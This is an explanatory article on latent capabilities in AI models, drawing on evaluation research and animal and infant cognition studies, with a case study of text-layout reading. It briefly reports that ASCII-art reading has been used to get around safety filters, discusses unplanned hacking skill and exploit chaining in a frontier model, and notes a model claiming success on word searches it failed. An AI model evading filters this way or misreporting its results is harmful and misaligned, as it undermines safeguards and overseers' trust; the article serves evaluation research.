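# Finding latent capabilities in AI models that nobody trained or tested for

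## What is a latent capability, and why can its developer miss it?

A latent capability is an ability that a trained AI model has but that has not appeared in ordinary use or testing. One example is reading text by its position on the page. In *Large Language Models Understand Layout*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a page of plain text that used spaces and line breaks to place three short exchanges in different parts of the page. They asked which name was in the top-left corner, and ChatGPT correctly answered James. When they removed the spacing but kept the words, ChatGPT answered that the text did not specify the name.

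ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained largely to predict how a text continues. That objective includes nothing specific to corners or columns. Li and colleagues also knew of no dataset designed to test for the skill, so they built one. Reading columns is harmless, but the same kind of training can leave a model with abilities that help someone break into computers, and developers choose their safeguards partly based on what their tests find.

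### How training produces skills that nobody named

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks the next token and adds it to the list, and the cycle repeats. Spaces and line breaks go into the same list, so the model receives a text's spatial layout, meaning its arrangement in rows and columns, as one long sequence with no second dimension.

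The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training that sets these weights into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it answer questions helpfully. The weights normally stay the same when a user later types a prompt, the text the model responds to. So if a new prompt brings out a skill that nobody had seen, the trained model could already do the task when given that prompt.

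Training a model to predict text can teach it skills that no developer intended. For example, some training texts contain tables whose columns are aligned with spaces. A model can predict the next entry more accurately if it tracks how far along the line the entry falls and which heading is above it. Training therefore tends to favour weights that track position, even if no developer ever thought about columns. Li and colleagues suspected that code, tables and similar material had this effect. Their experiments pointed mainly to code, but they lacked the computing power to check directly by training a model from scratch.

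Bengio and colleagues note that predicting the next word overlaps only partly with developers' real aim, which is a product that gives accurate and helpful information. They cite this as one reason developers struggle to predict what a model will do. This mismatch leaves the model without some skills its developers want, and it can also lead the model to learn skills nobody planned for.

### What an evaluation measures

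A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do some task. It needs a task and a scoring rule, and often has a threshold, a score at which the developer has promised to act. Harding and Sharadin separate the task into queries and prompts. For addition, the pair of numbers 23 and 34 is a query, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many prompts for it. The distinction matters because a model may succeed with one wording of a query and fail with another. A benchmark fixes a set of queries and a way of scoring them so that different researchers can run the same test.

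All of this assumes that somebody has named the task. Benchmarks take effort to build, and Harding and Sharadin observe that most capabilities of interest don't have one, so developers guess from performance on more general tests. Thresholds also apply only to capabilities that somebody has named. The OpenAI safety framework that Bengio and colleagues describe covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so it sets no threshold for a dangerous ability outside those categories.

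A score also does not settle what it means to have an ability. The 2026 paper *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* defines capability strictly, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition makes capabilities easy to measure, but under it a better prompt creates a new capability in a model whose weights have not changed. Harding and Sharadin instead ask whether, under some set of conditions, the model reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task.

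For a search, it is useful to define a capability, or ability, as a task or kind of task that a model can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not it does it by default. The word "achievable" makes this definition stricter than a view described in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which says that a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even one that is never active. Such a circuit has no practical effect until someone finds a way to switch it on. To look for signs of such circuits, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal activations to test whether it can read some piece of information from them.

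*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a set margin, which rules out lucky guesses. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how an average score can hide the difference between inability and unreliability. Two models attempt ten tasks four times each. One solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The other solves nine of the tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four. Both could have 24 successes in 40 attempts, yet the second can do three more tasks. The first model is the better tool for most purposes, but the second may be the greater worry for a harmful task, since a user can keep trying.

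### Two ways to be wrong

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the gap with two students. One knows the material but fails the exam because of nerves, while the other passes by cheating. An examiner who goes by the marks alone would wrongly conclude that the first student lacks the ability, a false negative (under-attribution), and that the second has it, a false positive (over-attribution).

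Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away success. A safety evaluator has good reason to share the complaint, because wrongly declaring a dangerous ability absent is often the more serious mistake. But anyone who looks for hidden abilities will also find many spurious ones. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. They propose varying the question. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

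The stripped page in the layout experiment served a similar purpose. It was a control condition, a version of a test that removes one possible explanation of success while keeping the rest the same. If ChatGPT had still found James without the spacing, the words alone would have been enough to reveal the answer. Evaluators must also watch for contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, because a model can then repeat an answer without working it out.

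The main defence against false negatives is elicitation, which is any procedure, from rewording a prompt to further training, meant to make a model show a capability it already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got from a model and what better methods could get. Nobody can measure it fully, since the best method may not exist yet. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up.

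### Four meanings of "never trained or tested for"

When people say a model was "never trained or tested for" an ability, they may mean that the developer did not aim for it in training, that no test covered it, that the model does not show it by default, or that nobody knows about it. These are separate claims, and different combinations of them are true in real cases.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its skill at hacking arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's own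 testers also found the ability. They were most concerned that the model could turn software flaws into the components of an attack and join them into a complete one, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic restricted access to the model. The model was not released with this unplanned ability undetected, because evaluators were already testing for hacking.

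The tests did not cover layout reading, but the skill was easy to see. ChatGPT answered an ordinary question about the top-left corner without special prompting, and people who had pasted a table into a chatbot had probably relied on the skill without naming it.

Developers know about some other abilities but deliberately block them in certain versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a person who uses only Fable will not see those abilities.

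GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is the clearest case of a model with an ability that nobody knew about. OpenAI had tested its arithmetic and found that it failed most simple problems such as multiplication, but this result was a false negative. According to the Gwern.net page *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of the model and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text game built on it, found in July 2020 that it could solve such problems when they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

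*NN Inner Monologue* also offers a guess at why the ability did not show by default. GPT-3 could do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it had to write out intermediate results to do a long calculation. But people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate that text tends to answer immediately. If this is right, training GPT-3 to predict text gave it the ability but also hid the ability by teaching it to skip the intermediate steps.

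A commenter under the LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* said the prompts were far from trivial to find and admitted almost quitting several times. Andy Matuschak points out in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the technique famous appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and he suggests that reliable evaluation before release may be impossible. The 19 months overstate how long the ability stayed hidden, since the game players had found it long before. But those players were customers, so their discovery is hardly reassuring for a developer.

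### Why users can get there first

Evaluators have limited time to test a model before its release. For Claude Mythos Preview, an outside summary entitled *Claude Mythos Preview* dates the first internal deployment to February 24, and Anthropic (2026) published its account of the model's capabilities and safety six weeks later, on April 7. Before the internal deployment, a team had just 24 hours for testing and ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel. *Section 4a*, a companion to the outside summary, reports that this testing missed the most concerning behaviours. Those were tendencies to misbehave, and tests for abilities may fare better or worse, but they face the same time limits.

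Users have no such deadline, and there are far more of them. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more by early 2026. Suppose a random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing out a hidden ability. A team that makes 100,000 attempts has roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. If only one user in a hundred makes one such attempt a week, the ability turns up about seven times every week. Real attempts are not random, and users may not notice an ability when it appears, so these figures show only how much the number of attempts matters.

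A developer's evaluators do have advantages, since they can fine-tune the model, inspect its activations and run it without safeguards. They can also practice on a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a known property to check whether a method can detect it. These tools work best when the evaluator already suspects something. Spending more weeks on the same list of suspected abilities will not reveal one that is missing from the list, whereas users try the model for purposes that no evaluator thought of.

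*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where one participant spoke of the model's large "capability surface". Because GPT-3 accepts arbitrary input, nobody could anticipate everything it might do. The workshop discussed letting a large community probe the model for misuse, but left open who should get access and on what terms. The people who found GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic discussed it openly, so others learned of it, but someone who found a way to do harm would have reason to keep quiet.

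## How are abilities found in animals and infants, and which methods carry over to AI?

Psychologists who study animals and infants also look for abilities that nobody designed, in subjects that cannot describe what they can do. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of animal minds, work in a cycle. Someone sees an animal do something that looks clever, and experimenters change the circumstances to find out what the behaviour depends on. Rival researchers then propose a simpler explanation, and someone designs an experiment to tell the two apart.

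The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and collect them after they crack. The crows may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or dropping nuts from a height may be a habit older than cars. An experimenter can compare how often the crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, while controlling for the time of day, the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree. If the cars make no difference, there is no reason to think the crows understand them.

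The primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call put fieldwork first because it "sets the problem", and they rely on experiments to identify the skill behind a behaviour. For instance, in 1988 Whiten and Byrne collected reports of apparent deception among primates, which gave researchers categories to analyse and refine. The equivalent for AI would be a collection of surprising things that users have seen models do. The discovery that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step began with such observations.

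Watching ordinary behaviour can miss many abilities, though. Captive great apes learn to point and to use sign language, while wild apes do neither. It is hard to tell whether captivity brings out an ability they already had or gives them a new one. Evaluators face the same question when they fine-tune a model and it succeeds at a task it used to fail.

### Success for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans also performed when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that the abilities were genuine.

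The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, recounts the results in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was out of sight. The horse had learned to watch the questioner for tiny involuntary movements that showed when to stop tapping. Pfungst himself made these movements even when he tried to suppress them.

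Sending the trainer away was a sensible control, but it ruled out only cues from the trainer, and any other questioner who knew the answer could still reveal it. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes apparatus that experimenters have since built to limit contact between the animal and the person running the test. Even so, Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that journals were still publishing studies without proper controls for cueing. In one manuscript that Beran reviewed, the same person set up each trial, watched the animal choose and recorded the choice.

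An animal can also succeed for the wrong reason without any help from people. In a study Farrer published in 1967, chimpanzees saw a picture, waited briefly and then had to pick the same picture from several choices to earn food. They soon chose correctly more than 90% of the time. But further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate discriminations instead of matching pictures the way a person would, according to *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), a paper that applies methods from animal research to language models. Unlike a general rule for matching, memorised choices like these don't help with a picture the animal has never seen.

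Claims about infants' abilities can be disputed for years. One such dispute began in 2007, when Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer individuals who help others. The infants watched a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one episode a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for the triangle or the square, they nearly always chose the triangle. Hamlin's team also tested whether the infants simply liked upward movement, and found no clear preference in that control.

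In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed a difference that these controls had missed. The circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill, but never in the episodes with the unhelpful square. They staged the show again and varied when the circle bounced. The infants tended to choose the character that appeared with the bouncing circle, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both episodes. Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in the new show might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone ran the experiment again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

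In 2024, 37 laboratories on five continents published the largest replication attempt, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

This is strong evidence against the original result, but the dispute continues. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that all 37 laboratories used the same method. Infants may not prefer helpers, or the method may fail to detect the preference, and the COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected the results. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story, in which one puppet drops a ball and another either returns it or takes it away. They measured where the infants looked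 instead of where they reached, and the infants looked more at the helper. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that still found the preference when it included the failed replications.

The reaching test alone now looks like weak evidence for the ability. AI evaluators can run a test millions of times at little cost, but as the 37 laboratories found, a larger sample cannot show whether the test measures the right thing.

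### Failure for the wrong reason

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, and he concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. But searching also requires an infant to remember the toy and coordinate several movements. Later researchers avoided these demands by measuring where infants looked. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* describes an experiment in which infants aged three and a half months expected a box hidden behind a rotating screen to stop the screen. This suggests that they knew the box was still there.

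Looking is easier for infants than searching, but it is harder to interpret. McMillan and colleagues note that a long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

The review *Now You See It, Now You Don't* concludes that dogs can follow an object that is moved while hidden, and that they remember for a considerable time where it went. Early researchers had concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because dogs often failed a harder version of Piaget's task. In this version, an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward in the new place and then shows the dog the empty container. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) attributes the failures at least partly to the container, which distracted the dogs so that they tracked it instead of the reward.

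These corrections came from people who changed the task. Giving more infants the cloth test would only have seemed to confirm Piaget's mistaken conclusion. But someone determined to find an ability can blame the task for every failure. Researchers who study whether chimpanzees understand other minds have explained away some negative results as the result of poor or unnatural experiments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves it unclear whether to reject the hypothesis or revise it. An explanation that blames the task should at least lead to a testable prediction. For instance, if the container distracts dogs, they should do better in tests without one.

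### Changing what the subject sees

Brannon and Terrace (2000) tested whether macaque monkeys could judge the number of items in a picture. A picture with more dots usually has more ink, so a monkey could succeed by comparing the dark areas. Keeping the total area the same removed that clue but created another, because the pictures with more dots then had smaller dots. Brannon and Terrace therefore varied the size of the dots as well. They used seven sets of stimuli, each meant to block a different way of succeeding without number.

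The number of items in a test can also change how the subject solves it. Bodily and colleagues (2008) gave pigeons a matching task and varied the number of pictures, keeping the procedure and the types of picture the same. The pigeons memorised associations when the set was small, such as 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. A language model can memorise far more than a pigeon, so even a benchmark with thousands of items may not force it to find the rule.

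New test items are useful only if they seem new to the subject. In one early study, researchers trained pigeons to match red and green and then tested them with yellow and blue. The birds did fairly well, but this may not be evidence of a general concept of matching. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* explains that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the test colours may not have seemed new to them. An evaluator who changes only the names in a well-known puzzle could make the same mistake with a language model.

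### Who has to prove what?

Researchers who doubt an animal's abilities often appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. Researchers often use it to favour explanations based on associative learning, in which an animal learns to link a stimulus or an action with what follows, over explanations that involve reasoning.

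Andrews and Huss (2014) object that sceptics must justify treating their own hypothesis as the default. Statisticians have a reason to start by assuming that a variable has no effect, because the experiment's design lets them calculate how surprising the data would be if that were true. But "the dog only learns associations" is a theory about how dogs work, and it needs evidence like any other theory.

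Critics also point out that different kinds of simplicity can conflict. Associative learning may look like the simpler mechanism, but if each new experiment with chimpanzees requires another learned rule to explain it, the theory that chimpanzees understand what others see or know may be simpler overall. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich (2017), Morgan argued that higher faculties should be rarer because they evolved from lower ones, and did not rely on simplicity. His argument does not transfer to language models, which did not evolve. To defend a similar default for them, a sceptic would need evidence about which solutions training tends to produce.

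How much evidence to demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jonathan Birch argues that scientists whose research on animals will guide welfare policy should consider the moral consequences of error when they set their standards of evidence. Others accept the principle but disagree with Birch about how much evidence should be required to treat an animal as sentient. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities in AI. A developer might reasonably add a safeguard on evidence too weak to support a scientific claim that the model has the ability.

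Another way to choose between explanations is "signature testing", which Taylor and colleagues (2022) recommend. Researchers record a subject's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes, because two theories may both predict that an animal will pass a test but predict different mistakes.

### Five principles and a test of a language model

Rane and colleagues condense the experience of animal researchers into five principles for testing language models:

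1. Design controls with an adversarial attitude, by looking for other explanations of your own result and testing them.
2. Check that the result holds when the stimuli change.
3. Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
5. Meet the subject where it is, so that the test gives it a fair chance, and note its general limitations.

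Meerkats illustrate the fourth principle. Adults injure prey before giving it to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers can call this "functional teaching" without deciding whether the adults have any idea of what the pups know. The same wording would suit many safety evaluations, since a model that can write a working cyberattack is a problem whatever is happening inside it.

Mitchell proposes six principles that largely overlap with these. The main additions are that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, such as mistaking a terrified monkey's expression for a happy smile, and that they should value negative results.

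Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference in GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Transitive inference is the ability to conclude that A is greater than C from the facts that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. In the first experiment, they gave the model six statements that ranked seven items, then asked it to compare every pair. They varied the wording between "bigger than" and ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random eight-character strings.

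GPT-4o made no errors on short problems such as comparing A with C. On the longer lists, its accuracy was 97% for animals in the true order, 92% for random strings and 78% for animals in reverse order, where the statements contradicted the facts. It also did better on items that were further apart in the ranking, as humans, pigeons and macaques do on similar tasks.

The second experiment in *Position* copied a standard animal test. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and learned whether it was correct. The researchers ranked seven words without telling the model their order, and trained it on the six pairs of neighbouring words. The earlier word in each pair was always correct. The model saw every pair ten times and learned the right answers within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on words it had never seen together, such as the second and sixth. Words from the middle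 of the ranking had been correct in some training pairs and wrong in others, so the model could not succeed by choosing a word that had always been right. Its accuracy on this test was 40%, roughly chance.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. Their results show that its success depended heavily on how they presented the problem, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Feedback on six pairs of arbitrary words fits six unrelated facts as well as it fits a single ranking, so GPT-4o may have been able to make the inference but failed to realise that there was a ranking to infer. A follow-up could tell it that the words had an order and then repeat the test. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

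Passing the animal version would not have been clear evidence of reasoning either. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute over whether animals that pass a simple five-item version are reasoning or have just been conditioned by the rewards.

### When human standards mislead

Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors that run opposite to anthropomorphism, the familiar error of crediting other things with human qualities. They call both errors anthropocentric because each wrongly treats human thinking as the standard. An evaluator commits the first, auxiliary oversight, by assuming that a failure always means the model lacks the ability, when something else about the task may have caused it.

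Voudouris and colleagues conclude, for example, that language models can do arithmetic but that the usual number format makes it harder. Models often made mistakes with sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999, which suggested that they could not add large numbers. But a model receives tokens, not individual digits, and the standard way of splitting a number into tokens can make the digits hard to line up. Voudouris and colleagues report that performance improved greatly when researchers forced the model to group digits from right to left.

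Hu and Frank (2024) found a similar problem in tests of grammar. One method was to ask a model which sentence was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, and the model passed if the grammatical one had the higher probability. The second method often gave better results. To answer the question, a model has to make judgements about language as well as follow the rules of grammar. Small models could fail to make the judgement but still follow the rules, much as Piaget's infants may have known where the toy was without being able to search for it.

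Comparisons between humans and models can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at tracking which verb goes with which subject in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

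Sometimes it is hard to tell which demands are irrelevant. Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many analogy problems, such as changing one string of letters by analogy with another. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test with a rearranged alphabet, and the models did much worse while people did about as well as before. They took this as evidence that the models had no robust ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting along the alphabet, which language models did badly without tools. If so, Lewis and Mitchell's control also introduced a second difficulty. Researchers could test this by giving the models each letter's position and checking whether the gap closes.

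Millière and Rathkopf call the second error mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from a human. If a model has learned a method of addition that works on new numbers, it can add, even if no person would do it that way. Farrer's chimpanzees also used a method unlike a human's, but it fell short because it worked only for particular pictures.

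### What is different about a model

Animal researchers work hard to make fair comparisons. Suppose one of Pavlov's dogs hears a tone with its food, another gets only the food, and the first later salivates more at the tone. The first dog may have learned to link the tone with food, or it may just salivate more than the other. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend testing each animal under both conditions, with one tone that comes with food and one that does not. With a model, an evaluator can run two identical copies from the same state and change a single word in the prompt. If the weights are fixed and each run starts fresh, nothing carries over between trials.

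Tests are also far easier to repeat on AI models. Infants lose interest quickly, and many infant measures give inconsistent results when researchers repeat them on the same child. An evaluator can give a model the same problem thousands of times to find out whether it always fails or only usually does. The evaluator can also retrain a copy of the model or change how it receives text, as in the arithmetic example. Animal researchers can't temporarily replace an animal's eyes to check whether poor vision caused a failure.

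Researchers can also look inside a model, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct way to find out whether an irrelevant factor caused a failure. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small models that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock. During training, the models developed a general method while they still had memorised answers that interfered with it. Their scores on new problems stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed the general method. But internal evidence can mislead, because researchers sometimes find information inside a model that has little effect on what the model does.

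Contamination is a problem that animal researchers do not have. A language model may well have read about Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans and Piaget's hidden toys, and seen many of the standard test questions. Even if it has never seen the exact question, it may piece together an answer from similar ones. A model that can explain transitive inference very persuasively may still be unable to apply it. Evaluators can still borrow the design of a classic experiment, but they should write new material for it.

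Biologists can also use an animal's way of life to guess which abilities it might have. Scrub jays hide food in many places, some of it perishable, so it made sense to test whether they remember what they hid, where and when. A model's training can suggest similar guesses. Mitchell cites research in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text, even on otherwise equivalent tasks. The researchers traced this to the model's training to predict the next token.

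Some AI systems can take animal tests more directly. The Animal-AI Testbed puts software agents in a simulated three-dimensional world and gives them tasks from animal research. The 2019 version had 300 tasks in 12 categories, including tool use and judging quantities. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues compared AI agents with children aged six to ten. Both did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better when they had to keep track of hidden objects or take a detour. A text-only language model can't move through a simulated world, so an evaluator would have to translate these tasks into words, which could add new difficulties.

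Some researchers think comparing language models with animals is unhelpful because the models depend on language and use enormous amounts of data and computing power, which makes them too different from any living creature. Rane and colleagues reply that animal researchers already study extremely varied minds and have found methods that work across them, though they concede that the results with language models may be less interesting than they hope. The reply is convincing for general methods, such as looking for rival explanations, which do not depend on the kind of subject being tested. It is a weaker defence of particular tasks. Psychologists have used transitive inference to test children since at least 1911, so the experiment on GPT-4o cannot show how well these methods would work for an ability that no human or animal has.

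## Can language models read text laid out in space, and how do they do it?

A person sees the arrangement of a page at a glance, but a language model has to work it out from a single sequence of tokens. Suppose a page has four short shopping lists, one in each corner:

```
A              B
soap           rope
lamp

C              D
milk           nails
               tea
```

Without the spacing and line breaks, the same words read "A B soap rope lamp C D milk nails tea", and nobody can tell whether the lamp is on list A or list B, or whether the tea is on list C or list D.

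The model receives the spaced version as roughly this sequence of tokens: A, a run of 14 spaces, B, a line break, soap, a run of 11 spaces, rope, a line break, lamp, and so on, ending with a run of 15 spaces and tea. (Models differ in how they divide text.) Each token arrives as a number. The number for a run of 14 spaces doesn't indicate that the run fills 14 columns, so the model can learn this only from how such runs appear in its training text. To put the tea on list D, the model has to use the fact that "D" and "tea" both start at the sixteenth character of their lines, even though about six other tokens separate them.

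A language model receives a prompt as one long line, but that line includes the spaces and line breaks, so it contains everything needed to rebuild the page. In 2023, some people discussing GPT-4 online doubted that models could work with text laid out in space. One argued that ChatGPT does not see lines arranged vertically, so it could draw pictures out of characters only by copying from its training data. When someone asked GPT-4, it generated a denial that it had any built-in understanding of two-dimensional layouts, but that denial was also predicted text and a poor guide to how well the model could read.

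### Scores with and without the layout

Li and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT for the name in the top-left corner, believe they were the first to study this ability systematically. Their test, TextLayoutQA, has 300 pages of shopping lists like the one above, each in a spaced and a stripped version. Each page has three questions about which products are on a named list, on two lists together or in a particular corner. Answers get an F-score, which falls when they leave out a product or add a wrong one.

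GPT-4-Turbo scored 65.4 out of 100 on the stripped pages and 98.8 on the spaced ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 61.8 to 87.8, and five smaller open models gained between 8 and 22 points. The stripped scores are well above zero because the words stay in their original order and a partly correct list earns partial credit.

Li and colleagues then padded the pages with other characters instead of spaces and kept the line breaks. GPT-4-Turbo did just as well with tabs as with spaces. It scored 93.9 with the caron, a rare accent mark, and 85.4 with the letter a, both far above its score on stripped text. So it can keep track of columns even when the padding is a character it has rarely or never seen used that way. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.8 with the letter a, worse than with no layout. But the letter a can run into the word beside it, which makes the products harder to pick out, so some of the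 drop may be unrelated to layout.

Layout mattered much less on real documents. It raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 65.0 to 69.6 on questions about the text of scanned documents, and from 82.5 to 85.5 on Chinese forms. A form usually puts each label next to its value, so a model can find most answers from word order alone. An evaluator who tested only real documents could have concluded that the model made little use of layout.

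### Did the skill come from code?

Models seem to acquire at least part of the skill in pretraining. Li and colleagues found that models without instruction training already predicted the spaced pages better than the stripped ones, and that instruction training widened the difference. They considered code the most likely source of the skill because indentation carries meaning in languages such as Python.

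To test this, they tried to make existing models forget the skill and relearn it. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 ordinary examples that contained no long runs of spaces. They trained other copies on the same examples plus 100,000 examples of code, or plus 100,000 questions about tables with aligned columns. These are the resulting scores on TextLayoutQA:

| Model | Before | Plain text | Plain text and code | Plain text and tables |
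|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 49.5 | 45.4 | 63.4 | 29.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.8 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 61.9 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 60.8 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 53.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 65.9 |

Every model did better with code than with plain text alone, which fits the hypothesis. But the gain was 18 points for ChatGLM3, six for Baichuan2-13B and less than two for the other three. The two Llama2 models improved after the training that was meant to make them forget. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier tendency to give long answers in the wrong format. If so, the test measures how well a model follows the required format as well as how well it reads layout, and code could have helped with either.

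Adding tables lowered every model's score compared with plain text, even though tables are full of aligned columns. The table questions asked for the contents of one cell, so the models may have learned to give short answers. Even a large, consistent gain from code would show only that code can restore the skill, not where the models originally got it.

### Where reading breaks down

A model reads a shopping list by comparing the positions of a few words, but a picture made of characters requires many more comparisons at once. For *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 such pictures by human artists and asked models to choose what each one showed from four options. People got 98.3% right. GPT-5, included in a later version of the benchmark, scored highest among the models, about 20 points above the open model DeepSeek-V3 but still far below people.

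Most models did badly. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on worked explanations of the pictures, its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 35.7%. That placed it fifth on their leaderboard, though guessing would give 25%. They suspect that tokenization limits the models, because each token joins characters that are side by side, which obscures which characters are above one another. A drawing of a dog, for example, becomes 13 tokens. They also note that people have used models' ability to read pictures made of characters to get around safety filters.

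Models read large grids less accurately than small ones, even when the content is trivial. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by showing them a grid of dots with a single X and asking which quarter of the grid it was in. Accuracy was 80% to 98% on the five smallest grids and 22% to 61% on the five largest, which went up to 300 by 300. The models usually named the quarter that matched their own estimate of the X's position, so their main problem was losing count of rows and columns.

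Results were worse on word searches. Claude earned 95% of the available credit for finding three-letter words in the smallest grids and almost none in the largest, which went up to 100 by 100. It still nearly always claimed to have found the word. All the models did best on words running left to right and worst on words running bottom to top.

Some of these failures came from the format of the grid. Bai and colleagues had put a space between neighbouring dots, and in OpenAI's models each dot became a separate token. When they removed the spaces, up to 32 dots merged into one token, and the models got much better at finding the correct quarter. When they also drew centre lines on the grid, Claude was almost always right.

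This seems to conflict with the suspicion that merging characters into tokens hurts models on drawings, but both could be true. A token for 32 dots saves the model some counting, but a token that joins a slash, a bracket and an underscore from a drawing of a dog hides where each character is.

### Drawing is harder than reading

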